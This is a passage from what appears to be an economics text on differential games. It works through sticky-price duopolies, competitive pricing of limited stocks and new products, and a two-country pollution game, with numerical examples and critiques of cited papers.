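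$$r\lambda = q - s(1+\beta)\lambda, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = \frac{q}{r + s(1+\beta)} .$$

A higher price earns the firm an extra $q$ a year, but this gain fades as the price returns to its usual level. It fades faster if the rival responds by selling more. Combining this with the steady-state price $p = a - 2q$ gives

$$q = \frac{a-c}{3 + \dfrac{s}{r+s(1+\beta)}} .$$

In the open-loop case, the rival follows a fixed plan and does not react, so $\beta = 0$ and $q = (a-c)(r+s)/(3r+4s)$. As $s$ grows without limit, $q$ tends to 25 and the price to 60, the Cournot result.

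**Feedback.** Here we have to find $\beta$. Try the value function $V = \tfrac12 kp^2 + hp + g$, which makes each firm's rule a straight line with slope $\beta = 1 - sk$. Putting it into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation and matching the terms in $p^2$ gives

$$3(sk)^2 - \left(6 + \frac rs\right)sk + 1 = 0 .$$

The larger solution would make the price unstable, so we need the smaller one. As $s$ grows, $sk$ tends to $1-\sqrt{2/3}$ and $\beta$ to $\sqrt{2/3} = 0.816$. Each firm then produces 28.2 and the price is 53.7. Fershtman and Kamien were the first to show that the feedback price stays below the Cournot price even in this limit.

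With a discount rate of 10% a year, the steady-state prices are:

| Speed $s$, per year | Time to close half the gap if output is constant | Open-loop price | Feedback price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | very long | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 52.9 | 50.3 |
| 1 | 8 months | 58.8 | 53.2 |
| 10 | 25 days | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Without limit | none | 60 | 53.7 |

If the price moves very slowly, today's output hardly affects it within the period a firm cares about, so the firm behaves as if it had no influence on the price.

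Cellini and Lambertini call an infinite speed of adjustment "more a mathematical curiosum than a theoretically relevant case", and argue that $s$ should not exceed 1. But the size of $s$ depends on the unit of time, since a speed of 12 per year is the same as 1 per month. The steady states also depend only on the ratio $r/s$, so very patient firms reach almost the same prices with slow adjustment as with instant adjustment.

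### Why each firm produces more

If Firm 1 permanently produces one more unit while Firm 2 follows a fixed plan, the price eventually falls by 1 euro. If Firm 2 instead follows the feedback rule, it cuts its output by 0.45 units as the price drops, and the price falls by only 0.55 euros. Extra output therefore costs Firm 1 less than in Cournot's model. Firm 2 reasons in the same way, so both produce more and neither gets the other to shrink. Each earns 833 thousand euros a year, compared with 938 thousand at the Cournot price.

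In Sorger's advertising game, reactions helped the firms by making them advertise less. Here they hurt the firms and help the customers.

The difference also appears before the market reaches a steady state. Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel, Bodnar and Mirota (2014), in *Dynamic Oligopoly with Sticky Prices*, solved for the whole path and found that, after a price collapse, both firms stop producing until the price has partly recovered. Firms that use feedback rules restart sooner than firms with fixed plans. If the price in the example falls to 10, with $s=1$ and $r=0.1$, they restart after about 33 days, compared with 65.

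They also corrected a misunderstanding about stability. Earlier authors had found that the open-loop steady state is a saddle point, so most paths for the price and the costate lead away from it. But only one starting value of the costate satisfies the optimality conditions, and it puts the firms on the path that leads to the steady state.

### Is the gap a product of continuous time?

The delay in price adjustment matters even in the limit as it shrinks to zero, because in continuous time a rival reacts as soon as the price starts to move, however fast it moves. In Cournot's model, the price has finished moving before anyone can react.

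Heston and Hu (2024), in *Technical Note–Dynamic Duopolistic Competition with Sticky Prices*, separated these two speeds by dividing time into periods. As the adjustment within a period becomes complete, the feedback price in their model converges to the Cournot price. They conclude that the gap between the two prices is an artefact of how the limit is taken in continuous time.

We can see this in a discrete version of the example without discounting, where the firms choose their outputs at the start of a period and sell at the price reached by its end. The condition for a steady state is the same as before, but $\beta$ depends on how much adjustment takes place within a period:

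| Share of the price adjustment completed before firms can react | Rival's response $\beta$ | Long-run price |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.82 | 53.7 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 54.8 |
| Half | 0.19 | 57.9 |
| All | 0 | 60 |

If all the adjustment happens within the period, last period's price has no effect on this period's, so the firms have no reason to react to it. The continuous-time result is therefore a reasonable approximation where firms can change their output much faster than the price moves, but a poor one for fishing crews who learn the price only after landing their catch.

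Bernhard and Deschamps (2024), in *Cournot oligopoly*, use another discrete model, in which firms sell a fixed share of their output at last period's price and the rest at the current price. They too recover the Cournot price when the stickiness disappears. With stickiness, the long-run price is lower, and the price alternates above and below it as it converges. A high price last period makes firms produce more, which lowers the current price, so they produce less next period. With two firms, half the output sold at last period's price and a discount factor of 0.95, the deviation from the long-run price changes sign every period and shrinks by only 11%.

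Bernhard and Deschamps also report that stickiness raises profits, but their table appears to contain an error. For two firms, it lists a total profit of 309 for each firm, compared with 180 without stickiness. Their own long-run price implies a profit of about 154 each, so stickiness lowers profits by about 14%.

### Rules that are not straight lines

The feedback solution above started from a guess that the value function is quadratic. In 1990 Tsutsui and Mino showed that other guesses also work and can lead to much higher prices.

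To construct these equilibria, we solve for the output rule directly. Since $s\lambda = p - c - q$, we can remove the value function's slope from the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. If $r$ is tiny compared with $s$, then $rV$ is close to the firm's long-run profit per year, which we call $\pi$, and the equation becomes

$$\pi = (p-c)\,q - \tfrac12q^2 + (p-c-q)(a-2q-p).$$

With the numbers from the example, this is

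$$\tfrac32\left(q - 33.3\right)^2 = (p-60)^2 + \pi - 833.3 .$$

Each value of $\pi$ gives a different curve in the plane of price and output. At $\pi = 833.3$ the curve reduces to two straight lines, one of which is the linear rule. For larger $\pi$ the rule is curved, and output rises until the price reaches 60 and then falls. As in Case's advertising game, the equations do not determine the firms' long-run profit.

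With discounting, we first have to differentiate the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, a step that Rincón-Zapatero applies to a wide class of games. The result is a differential equation for the rule itself:

$$\frac{dq}{dp} = \frac{a-q-p-(1+r/s)(p-c-q)}{a-c-3q}.$$

A first-order equation like this has a whole family of solutions, and nothing in the game fixes the one free constant.

The slope of a rule at its steady state determines the long-run price. For negligible $r$:

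| Rival's response $\beta$ to a price one euro higher | Long-run price | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 (linear rule) | 53.7 | 28.2 | 833 |
| 0 | 60 | 25 | 938 |
| −0.31 | 65 | 22.5 | 984 |
| −0.5 (limit) | 70 | 20 | 1,000 |

At a steady-state price of 65, the rival responds to a lower price by producing more. If a firm permanently adds one unit, the price falls by 1.44 euros instead of 0.55, so expanding is unattractive. The rival's response works like a punishment, but unlike a trigger strategy it requires no memory, because each firm only has to look at the current price.

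At 70, the collusive price, the reaction becomes so strong that the price no longer returns to its steady state after a disturbance. Firms can therefore approach collusion but not reach it. They also have to be patient, since with a discount rate of 10% the limit is 67.1 if $s=1$ and only 55.5 if $s=0.1$. Piga (2000), in *Competition in a duopoly with sticky price and advertising*, likewise finds that firms that choose both output and advertising can approximate collusion only if the discount rate is small enough.

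### Which prices the rules cover

The main objection to the nonlinear rules is that most of them fail from some starting prices. The rule that leads to 65 has another, unstable steady state at 75. From a price above 75, both firms would keep cutting output as the price rose, until they sold nothing and the price reached 110. Yet the equation gives each firm 984 thousand euros a year, so its solution is false in that range. This matters even if the market starts at 65, because a firm could push the price past 75 by halting production for a while.

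A price ceiling would avoid this problem. With a ceiling of 74 in the example, the price cannot enter the range where the rule fails, and for very patient firms the rule is an equilibrium from every price the market can reach. Such a ceiling could come from a regulator or from unlimited imports at that price.

Rules that lead to prices below 53.7 have a worse problem, because they specify no output above a certain price. The curve with a steady state at 50, for example, ends at 50.9. Only the linear rule covers all prices without a ceiling. That is a good reason to prefer it in an unregulated market, but a weak one where something already limits the price.

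With a suitable ceiling, the model allows any long-run price from 53.7 to just under 70. The Cournot price is in the middle of this range, so we cannot tell from the theory whether slow adjustment makes the market more or less competitive than in Cournot's model. Piga suggests that the firms could choose a nonlinear equilibrium in talks before the game. They would both prefer one with a long-run price close to 70, but competition law usually forbids such talks.

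*On a Nonlinear Feedback Strategy Equilibrium of a Dynamic Game* deals with a game in which the state does not enter the payoffs. The open-loop and linear feedback equilibria both coincide with Cournot's, but a nonlinear rule can bring the players close to collusion.

### More firms and other changes to the model

With $N$ identical firms, each one faces $N-1$ rivals that all cut back when the price falls. The feedback price then approaches the price-taking level quickly. From the limit that Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel and colleagues derive for fast adjustment, the example gives:

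| Number of firms | Cournot price | Linear feedback price | Price-taking level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 53.7 | 43.3 |
| 5 | 38.6 | 29.6 | 26.7 |
| 10 | 26.7 | 19.9 | 19.1 |

(Their matching formula for output contains an error. It gives 44.5 per firm for two firms instead of 28.2.)

Cellini and Lambertini add a third solution, which they call closed-loop. Its price is even lower, at 52.9 for two patient firms. They treat the rivals' costates as if they depended only on time, so each firm expects its rivals to raise output by one unit for every euro the price rises. The resulting rules are best replies only along the equilibrium path, although Cellini and Lambertini describe the solution as subgame perfect.

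Other changes to the model matter less. Fershtman and Kamien (1990), in *Turnpike Properties in a Finite-Horizon Differential Game*, give the game a final date and find that the price still stays close to the infinite-horizon game's steady state most of the time. Valentini and Vitale (2018), in *Uncertainty and Risk-aversion in a Dynamic Oligopoly with Sticky Prices*, find that uncertainty and risk aversion make the firms produce more and lower the price, but the effect disappears when the price adjusts instantly. In Piga's model, firms can also advertise, and advertising rather than output explains why the open-loop price is higher than the linear feedback price. Advertising by one firm helps both, and firms that use linear feedback rules leave more of it to their rival.

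### When two firms act like one maximiser

Margaret Slade worked out when a set of competing firms behaves as though it were maximising a single function. The one-shot Cournot game meets the conditions. Its two firms choose the same outputs as one manager who maximises

$$100(q_1+q_2) - \tfrac32\left(q_1^2+q_2^2\right) - q_1q_2 .$$

Such a function exists because an extra unit from either firm reduces the other's marginal profit by the same amount. It differs from the firms' joint profit, and maximizing joint profit would lead to a price of 70.

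The long-run price in the dynamic game is the one a planner would choose to maximise the firms' total profit plus a fraction of the consumers' surplus, which is the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they pay. A fraction of 0 gives the collusive price, 0.5 gives Cournot's, 0.72 gives the linear feedback price and 1 gives the price-taking level. These fractions match only the steady state. To reproduce the firms' reactions at every price too, the planner would need a different objective, and Rincón-Zapatero's result for resource extraction does not guarantee that one exists for this market.

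### Whether real firms behave this way

Real prices are sticky. Bernhard and Deschamps cite a European Central Bank study of eleven euro-area countries in which only 12.3% of prices changed in an average month, or 8.5% excluding sales. But these are individual prices that stay the same for months and then jump, while the model's price changes continuously and is set by the market rather than the firms. The study therefore supports the general idea of slow adjustment but not this equation, and it provides no evidence about how firms react to each other.

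A direct test would measure how firms change their output after an unexpected rise in the price. Firms with fixed plans would not respond. In the example, firms that follow the linear rule would each produce 0.82 more units for each euro the price rose, and firms that ignore their influence on the price would each produce 1 more. Those two responses would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. A nearly collusive rule should be easier to recognise, because output would fall when the price rose.

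*Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Chu, Gao and Zhang, 2026) shows that firms may not need to know a great deal to calculate an equilibrium, which addresses one reason to doubt the model. In the paper's discrete-time version, each firm sees only the market price and its own output, and does not even know it has a rival. It uses least squares to estimate how the price depends on its own output and the previous price. It then adopts the best linear rule for that estimate, adds some random variation to learn more, and repeats the process.

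They prove that, under a stability condition, the firms' rules converge to the linear feedback equilibrium. Each firm misestimates the price equation, but the error helps it. When the price is high, the rival produces more, which pulls the price down, and the firm mistakes this for the market's own tendency to return to normal. Its estimate therefore includes the rival's reaction, which is what it needs to choose its best output.

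But learning can be slow, and if the equilibrium is not stable enough, the firms' rules may keep oscillating. In simulations with two firms, both earned less while learning than they would have in equilibrium. When prices were very sticky, the combined gains of firms and consumers also fell. Publishing the market's total output made learning much faster and reduced these losses. With a slightly curved demand function, the firms still found a good linear approximation to the equilibrium. However, the firms in this study consider only linear rules, so their success in finding the linear equilibrium does not show that firms free to use other rules would choose it over a more profitable equilibrium.

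## Pricing a limited stock or a new product against a rival

In the sticky-price market, firms chose their output and the market set the price. Airlines, hotels and concert promoters instead set their own prices for a fixed number of seats or rooms. *Dynamic Pricing of Perishable Assets Under Competition* (Gallego and Hu, 2014) models rivals who each have a stock to sell before a deadline, after which anything left is worthless. The states are the remaining stocks and the controls are the prices.

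### A seat has a cost even if it is already paid for

Let $x_i$ be seller $i$'s remaining stock and $d_i$ its sales per day, so that $dx_i/dt = -d_i$. Suppose two sellers have ten days left, no unit costs and the demand

$$d_i = 10 - 2p_i + p_j .$$

Each seller maximises its revenue, the integral of $p_i d_i$. The Hamiltonian for an open-loop plan is

$$H_i = (p_i - \lambda_i)\, d_i .$$

The costate $\lambda_i$, the value of one more seat, appears where a production cost would, because a seller who sells a seat today cannot sell it later. The stock affects neither demand nor current revenue, so without discounting the costate equation is $d\lambda_i/dt = 0$, and $\lambda_i$, the shadow price of a seat, stays constant until the deadline. If seats are left over at the end, the shadow price is zero.

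Setting the derivative of $H_i$ with respect to $p_i$ to zero and using $p_1 = p_2 = p$ gives

$$p = \frac{10 + 2\lambda}{3} .$$

With ample stock, the shadow price $\lambda$ is 0, the price is 3.33 euros, and each seller sells about 67 units. If each has only 50 units, they have to raise the price to 5 euros to slow sales to 5 a day each, which implies a shadow price of 2.50 euros.

Each seller earns more when seats are limited, making 250 euros with 50 seats and 240 with 40, compared with 222 with ample stock. With 50 seats, each charges 5 euros, the same price they would choose if they could collude.

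An extra seat is worth 2.50 euros to a seller whose rival doesn't change its plan. If both sellers change their plans after one receives an extra seat, that seller gains only 1.67 euros and the other loses 1.67.

Gallego and Hu's general solution also includes shadow prices for the effects of firms' stocks on each other. A seller might raise its price to make the rival sell out early and then have the market to itself. In the example, the seller would not earn more this way. Once the rival has sold out, demand for the remaining seller is $15 - 1.5p$. A seller who charged 6 euros while the rival charged 5 would be the only one left for the last 1.7 days, but would earn only 213 euros in total. But with 60 seats each, a seller would earn more by raising its price very slightly, so each would also have to assign a shadow price to the other's stock.

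Prices can still change over time when demand does. Suppose the 10 in the demand formula becomes 8 for the first five days and 12 for the last five, because business travellers book late. If each firm has 50 seats, the price rises from 4.33 to 5.67 euros while the shadow price stays at 2.50. Gallego and Hu prove that, in general, the firms play an ordinary one-shot pricing game at each moment with that moment's demand, and only the constant shadow prices link one moment to the next.

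### Random customers

Real customers do not arrive at a steady rate. Gallego and Hu show that the solution for demand known in advance still gives firms two usable policies. Firms can keep to the calculated prices or let prices depend on the remaining stocks. Both policies are *asymptotic equilibria*, which means that as demand and stocks grow together, a firm's gain from being the only one to deviate becomes negligible relative to revenue.

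The theorem is more reassuring for a large concert than for the last few seats on a plane. If both sellers charge the fixed price at which expected demand equals their stock, a seller with 5 seats can expect to sell 82% of them, compared with 94% for 50 seats and 99.4% for 5,000. These figures leave out customers who switch after one seller sells out.

### When each seller can see the other's stock

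If demand is certain, seeing the rival's stock makes little difference in this example. Suppose Seller 1 charges 5.50 euros for the first five days. It sells 20 seats and Seller 2 sells 27.5. The prices that clear the remaining stocks are then 4.50 euros for Seller 1 and 5 euros for Seller 2, so Seller 2 has no reason to change its price. Seller 1 earns 245 euros instead of 250.

With random demand, each sale changes the competition that follows. Suppose each seller has one ticket left, a tenth of a day remains, and the demand formula now gives the average rate of sales. Let $W$ be the value of having a ticket when the rival has one too, and $M$ its value when the rival has sold out. With $s$ the time left, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation is

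$$\frac{dW}{ds} = \max_{p_1}\left\{ d_1\,(p_1 - W) + d_2\,(M - W) \right\}.$$

The first term is Seller 1's gain from selling its own ticket. The second is its gain when the rival sells, because Seller 1 then becomes the only seller. Since half the customers lost through a higher price go to the rival, the equilibrium price is

$$p = \frac{10 + W + M}{3} .$$

Solving backwards from the deadline gives $W = 2.06$, $M = 2.73$ and a price of 4.93 euros. A seller who had the same $W$ but ignored the benefit of the rival selling out would charge 4.71. As soon as one ticket sells, the other seller raises its price to 6.36.

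In *Dynamic Price Competition with Capacity Constraints* (2024), Betancourt, Hortaçsu and colleagues call these two influences the *own-scarcity effect* and the *competitor-scarcity effect*. In their model, any number of firms sell different products to customers who arrive at random, and every firm knows how much stock the others have left. They find that prices rise most when the firm with the smallest stock makes a sale. That firm is closest to leaving the market, so its rivals keep their prices relatively high to send customers its way, while it charges relatively little. Martínez de Albéniz and Talluri (2011) had found a stricter version of this pattern, in which firms with identical products sell in a fixed order.

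Competition is strongest when firms have equal stocks, and a firm may then cut its price sharply to make them unequal. A single owner of all the products would try to keep every one available so that later customers have more choice.

The resulting prices can be so low that they hurt customers as well as firms. Early buyers take the seats at low prices, leaving none for people who arrive later and need them more. Betancourt and colleagues call this the *Bertrand scarcity trap*, and it arises only when demand is uncertain. (In a Bertrand game, firms compete by setting prices.) A firm that holds back a seat gets only part of the benefit to its eventual buyer, and competition makes holding it back even harder. In some of their examples, both firms and customers would gain if the firms could commit to higher prices.

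Their theory guarantees a unique equilibrium only while competitor-scarcity effects are not too large. These effects are always small enough close to the deadline, but earlier there may be several equilibria, and prices can jump.

### Many sellers

A limited stock can constrain a firm's sales even when there is no deadline. In *Dynamic Bertrand Oligopoly* (2010), each firm can produce only a fixed total over its lifetime, and its price depends on how much every firm has left. According to *Fare Game* (Aydın, Parmaksız and Sircar, 2025), games of this type become computationally intractable with more than five firms.

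*Fare Game* uses a mean field game instead, in which each seller responds to the average price $\bar p$. A seller with $k$ tickets left charges

$$p_k = \tfrac12\left(a + c\,\bar p + V_k - V_{k-1}\right),$$

where $a$ and $c$ describe demand and $V_k$ is the value of having $k$ tickets. The difference $V_k - V_{k-1}$ is the shadow price again. There is no competitor-scarcity effect, because no single seller's stock matters to the others. *Competition between DEXs through Dynamic Fees* (2026), a model of two cryptocurrency exchanges, removes most of this effect by assumption even though there are only two players: it treats a change in one exchange's inventory as having a negligible effect on the other's value function.

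In Aydın and colleagues' simulations, stronger competition lowers prices but also slows sales. They attribute the slower sales to cautious pricing, which is hard to reconcile with the lower prices. A simpler explanation is that raising the competition parameter in their demand formula reduces demand even when prices stay the same. When everyone charges 0.5, raising the parameter from 0 to 0.4 cuts a seller's rate of sales from 0.5 to 0.36. Chen and Nakano (2026), in *Mean Field Games in Dynamic Ticket Pricing with Overselling and Cancellations*, warn that this feature of the formula limits what the comparison can show about competition.

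The proof that an equilibrium exists also covers only extremely weak competition. For the stock sizes in the simulations, it requires the competition parameter to be below $10^{-30}$. Aydın and colleagues note that the bound could be improved. With a parameter of 0.4, their algorithm reached practically the same answer from ten random starting points.

In Chen and Nakano's model, sellers can overbook and customers can cancel. A seller pays a penalty if passengers are left without seats at departure. The penalty is proportional either to the number of those passengers or to its square, in which case each additional passenger costs more than the last. When cancellations were rare, the proportional penalty was better at reducing how often sellers ended up overbooked, and the quadratic one was better at preventing severe overbooking. When sellers expected many late cancellations, they charged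 less early on and overbooked more.

### New products: a sale can be worth more than its price

Unlike an airline with a fixed number of seats, a firm launching a product can usually make more units, but each sale affects later costs and demand. Dockner and Jørgensen (1988) studied this in *Optimal Pricing Strategies for New Products in Dynamic Oligopolies* as a game with open-loop strategies, in which a firm's unit costs fall as its total output grows.

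Let $N_i$ be firm $i$'s total sales so far, $c_i$ its current unit cost and $\lambda_i$ the worth to the firm of one more past sale. If only the firm's own costs depend on its past sales, the Hamiltonian is

$$H_i = (p_i - c_i + \lambda_i)\, d_i .$$

The sign of $\lambda_i$ has changed because the state now counts units sold instead of units left. If a sale brings future benefits, they act like a discount on today's cost, so the firm should charge less than if it cared only about current profit. If a sale mainly uses up future customers, $\lambda_i$ is negative and the firm should charge more.

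**Learning.** Take the same demand formula, now per month, and a sales period of ten months. Each firm's unit cost starts at 7 euros and falls by 0.075 euros with every unit it makes. Without discounting, the costate equation is

$$\frac{d\lambda_i}{dt} = -0.075\, d_i = \frac{dc_i}{dt},$$

so $c_i - \lambda_i$ never changes. At the end $\lambda_i = 0$, which means that each firm should price throughout as if its cost were already the final one. The solution is a constant price of 6 euros. Each firm sells 40 units and its cost falls to 4. It loses 1 euro on each of the first units and makes 2 euros on each of the last.

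Each firm earns 20 euros over the whole period. If both had ignored learning and considered only current profit, the price would have started at 8 and fallen to 6.70, and each would have earned 34 euros. Either firm would earn less if it alone ignored learning, so the benefit goes to the customers.

With discounting, later savings count for less, so the price starts higher and falls over time. The open-loop calculation leaves out another motive, which is that a firm that sees its rival's sales can keep the rival's costs up by taking its customers. The calculation also uses a straight-line cost curve, an assumption that *Subsidizing a New Technology* (2024) calls empirically questionable.

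**Word of mouth and saturation.** In the model that Frank Bass published in 1969, people buy a new product partly on their own initiative and partly because others already have it. Let $n$ be the share of potential customers who have bought from either firm, and multiply both firms' demand by

$$g = (0.2 + n)(1 - n).$$

This factor rises until 40% have bought, because buyers tell others, and then falls as the market runs out of new customers. Keep the unit cost at 4 euros and ignore discounting. A new buyer now affects both firms equally, whichever one made the sale, and solving the open-loop conditions gives

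$$p = 6.4 - 0.4\left(\frac{g_T}{g}\right)^{5/6},$$

where $g_T$ is the factor on the final date. The firms should start low if customers will be more receptive at the end than they are at launch, and high if they will be less receptive.

| Sales period | Two rivals' price | Price if one manager ran both firms |
|---|---|---|
| Ends when 40% have bought | rises from 5.75 to 6.00 | rises from 5.98 to 7.00 |
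| Ends when 80% have bought | rises from 6.00 to 6.15, returns to 6.00 | rises from 7.00 to 7.76, returns to 7.00 |
| No word of mouth ($g = 1-n$), ends at 50% | falls from 6.18 to 6.00 | falls from 7.88 to 7.00 |

The rivals' prices follow the same pattern as the single manager's but move much less. Each rival gets only part of the benefit from a new buyer, and would get that part even if the other firm made the sale. Dockner and Jørgensen likewise found that the best price path under competition sometimes has the same shape as under monopoly, though its level and rate of change differ.

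Later papers changed the assumptions about the market. Dockner and Fruchter, in *Dynamic strategic pricing and speed of diffusion*, found that faster diffusion gives competing firms a reason to lower their prices. Nascimento and Vanhonacker, in *Strategic pricing of differentiated consumer durables in a dynamic duopoly*, modelled differentiated products and more realistic demand, and had to compute the price paths numerically. *Dynamic Pricing of New Products in Competitive Markets* models markets where no firm has market power as a mean field game, and proves that it has exactly one equilibrium.

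*The Impact of Competitive Entry in a Developing Market* examines how a firm should price before its first rival arrives. A monopolist that ignores everything after the rival's entry charges less than one that plans for that period, because it sees no value in saving customers for later. A monopolist that does not expect a rival may charge too much, because it saves customers whom the rival will then take.

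### Do sellers price this way?

Aydın and colleagues compare their model qualitatively with 2022 airfares on four routes, without fitting it to the data. Fares generally rose towards departure, and on three of the routes they dropped shortly before it, as in the model. But rising fares alone are weak evidence for the model, because fares also rise in the example with late business travellers, where the shadow price does not change.

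A companion paper to Betancourt and colleagues' theory, *Dynamic Price Competition*, estimates the model from daily prices and bookings for competing US airlines. Compared with the equilibrium, simpler pricing rules based on those used inside one large airline raise revenue by 4–5% and consumer surplus by 3%. These gains support the idea of a scarcity trap, but the airline's use of simpler rules suggests that it does not set its fares by solving the game.

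The assumption that customers buy at once or leave has better support. Betancourt and colleagues cite a study that found little sign that people delay buying tickets, based on two years of browsing data from a large US-based international airline.

There is less evidence about how firms price new products. Researchers first used Bass's model to forecast adoption, and according to *Subsidizing a New Technology*, the firm in those early studies made no decisions, including about price. Even a good forecast from such a model cannot show that firms chose their launch prices with future costs, future customers or a rival in mind.

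## Countries that share a stock of pollution

One country's emissions can harm its neighbours as much as itself. Frederick van der Ploeg and Aart de Zeeuw set out a simple game between countries in this position in 1992. Dockner and Long studied the two-country version in *International Pollution Control*, a 1991 working paper that became a journal article in 1993.

Each country $i$ emits $E_i$ as a by-product of what it produces. Both countries' emissions add to one stock $S$, and nature removes a fixed share $k$ of the stock each year:

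$$\frac{dS}{dt} = E_1 + E_2 - kS, \qquad J_i = \int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\left[A E_i - \tfrac12 E_i^2 - \tfrac12 b S^2\right]dt .$$

Take $A = 1$, $k = 0.1$, $b = 0.03$ and $r = 0.05$. A country that ignored the damage would emit 1. If both did so, the stock would rise to 20.

### Three steady states

Let $c$ be the cost a country attaches to one more unit of pollution. The country's best emission level is then $E = A - c$. In a steady state, the two countries' combined emissions equal the amount removed naturally, so $2E = kS$. The solutions differ only in the value of $c$.

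**Cooperation.** An extra unit does damage of $bS$ a year to each country. It decays at the rate $k$, and the countries discount later damage at the rate $r$, so its total cost in a steady state is $c = 2bS/(r+k) = 0.4S$. This gives

$$S = \frac{2A(r+k)}{k(r+k)+4b} = 2.22 .$$

**Fixed plans.** In an open-loop equilibrium each country counts only its own damage. The cost halves to $0.2S$, and the stock settles at 4.00.

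**Linear feedback.** Try the value function $V = -\tfrac12\alpha S^2 - \beta S - \mu$, so that each country emits $E = A - \beta - \alpha S$. Matching the terms in $S^2$ in the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation gives a quadratic equation for the feedback coefficient:

$$3\alpha^2 + (2k+r)\,\alpha = b .$$

With the numbers above, $3\alpha^2 + 0.25\alpha = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 1/15$. (The negative root would make the stock grow without limit.) The terms in $S$ give $\beta = 2A\alpha/(r+k+3\alpha) = 0.381$, and the steady state is

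$$S = \frac{2(A-\beta)}{k+2\alpha} = 5.31 .$$

| | Emissions per country at the start, $S=0$ | Long-run emissions per country | Long-run stock | Value to each country from $S=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.38 | 0.11 | 2.22 | 1.45 |
| Fixed plans | 0.50 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.68 |
| Linear feedback | 0.62 | 0.27 | 5.31 | −0.88 |

If neither country ever emitted anything, each would have a value of zero. With linear feedback both do worse than that.

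Both countries emit more under the linear rule than they would if the other followed a fixed plan, for the same reason that kept the neighbours from draining their cellar. Each extra unit of pollution makes the other country cut its emissions by 0.067 a year. Half of the extra unit is therefore gone after 4.2 years, instead of the 6.9 years that natural decay alone would take. At a stock of 4, an extra unit costs the country that emits it 0.65, instead of the 0.80 it would cost against a fixed plan.

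The difference between plans and rules depends on the damage function. In *An Integral Transformation Approach to Differential Games*, Boucekkine, Fabbri and colleagues (2025) assume that damage is proportional to the stock. No country then has a reason to react to the stock, as in the cellar with proportional damage, so the open-loop equilibria are also Markov-perfect.

### Rules under which pollution breeds pollution

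Dockner and Long found many other feedback equilibria by the method that Tsutsui and Mino had used for sticky prices. In these equilibria, the emission rule $E(S)$ satisfies

$$\frac{dE}{dS} = \frac{(r+k)(E-A)+bS}{3E-A-kS} .$$

A steady state is stable if the rule's slope there is less than $k/2$, since otherwise the two countries' extra emissions would outrun nature's extra removal. The lowest stock that passes this test is

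$$S = \frac{2A(2r+k)}{k(2r+k)+4b} .$$

This is the cooperative formula with the discount rate doubled, so the two stocks converge as the countries become more patient.

| Discount rate | Cooperative stock | Lowest stable stock with smooth nonlinear rules | Stock with linear rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.22 | 2.86 | 5.31 |
| 1% | 1.68 | 1.82 | 4.63 |
| Close to 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 4.46 |

Near the low stocks, each country emits more when the stock of pollution is higher. In the equilibrium that leads to a stock of 3, each emits 0.044 more for every extra unit of pollution. A country that pollutes more can therefore expect its neighbour to do the same, which makes restraint worthwhile.

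Dockner and Long's model has two identical countries with complete information, and both would have to choose the same rule from infinitely many. They did not conclude that governments could do without environmental agreements.

*A note on cooperative versus non-cooperative strategies in international pollution control* (Rubio and Casino, 2002) showed that the rules also work only if the initial stock is above the efficient one. For example, the rule that leads to a stock of 3 has a second, unstable steady state at about 2.71. If the stock starts below that, the rule has both countries emit less and less as the stock falls, until they stop emitting altogether. But the first unit of emissions does almost no harm in a clean environment, so either country would gain by breaking the rule.

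The problem remains even if the pollution stock starts above 2.71 because, as with sticky prices, a single country could move the stock into the range where the rule fails. Jaakkola and Wagener (2026), in *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*, therefore doubt that such rules are best responses at all.

Franz Wirl raised another objection in 2007, when he showed that the smooth nonlinear rules bring the countries closer to cooperation only for certain shapes of the benefit function.

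### Equilibria with sudden cuts

Jaakkola and Wagener repair the nonlinear equilibria by letting emissions jump at certain stocks. Applied to the two-country example, their conditions allow the following equilibrium:

- While the stock is below 2.22, each country emits between 0.70 and 0.73.
- At 2.22, which the stock reaches in less than two years, both cut their emissions at once to 0.11 and the stock stays there.
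- If the stock ever rises above 2.22, both emit a little more than nature can remove, and it drifts up to about 3.48.

The threat of this drift keeps both countries at 0.11. Starting with no pollution, each country has a value of 1.28, compared with 1.45 under cooperation and −0.88 with linear rules. The long-run stock is efficient, even at a discount rate of 5%, but the countries reach it too fast. Before they reach it, an extra unit of emissions by one country mainly makes both cut back sooner, so it lowers that country's value only slightly.

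Jumps cause the same problem as the fishing boat's on-off rule, where no path satisfied the equation of motion. Jaakkola and Wagener assume that the state stays put at such a point while the players switch rapidly between two actions, and they average the payoffs accordingly. This gives every combination of strategies a definite payoff. They prove that a player has exactly one best response to almost any strategies the others choose, and that rapid switching never occurs in equilibrium. The proofs cover only games with a single state variable.

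They also describe all the symmetric equilibria that have finitely many jumps. The linear equilibrium, the focus of most earlier research, is the worst of those with a continuous value function, whatever the starting stock. Equilibria with a jump in the value can be even worse at high stocks. If many small countries all emit heavily, no one country can stop the stock from rising even by closing all its factories, so each may as well emit heavily too.

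No equilibrium is best from every starting stock. *Jump Equilibria in Public-Good Differential Games with a Single State Variable* (Schumacher, Reddy and Engwerda, 2022) shows that the countries can get as close as they like to the best attainable value from all starting stocks at once, but according to Jaakkola and Wagener, getting closer requires more and more jumps.

### A climate calibration

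Jaakkola and Wagener applied the model to five identical "major powers" to see how much the choice of equilibrium could matter for climate policy. The stock is the carbon emitted so far, starting at 0.5 trillion tonnes. They used a discount rate of 1.5% a year and a natural decay rate of 0.1%. If the powers ignored climate damage, they would together emit 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year.

The remaining parameters follow from assuming that the efficient long-run stock is 1 trillion tonnes and that, under full cooperation, a tonne of carbon emitted today would cause $400 of damage (about $109 per tonne of carbon dioxide).

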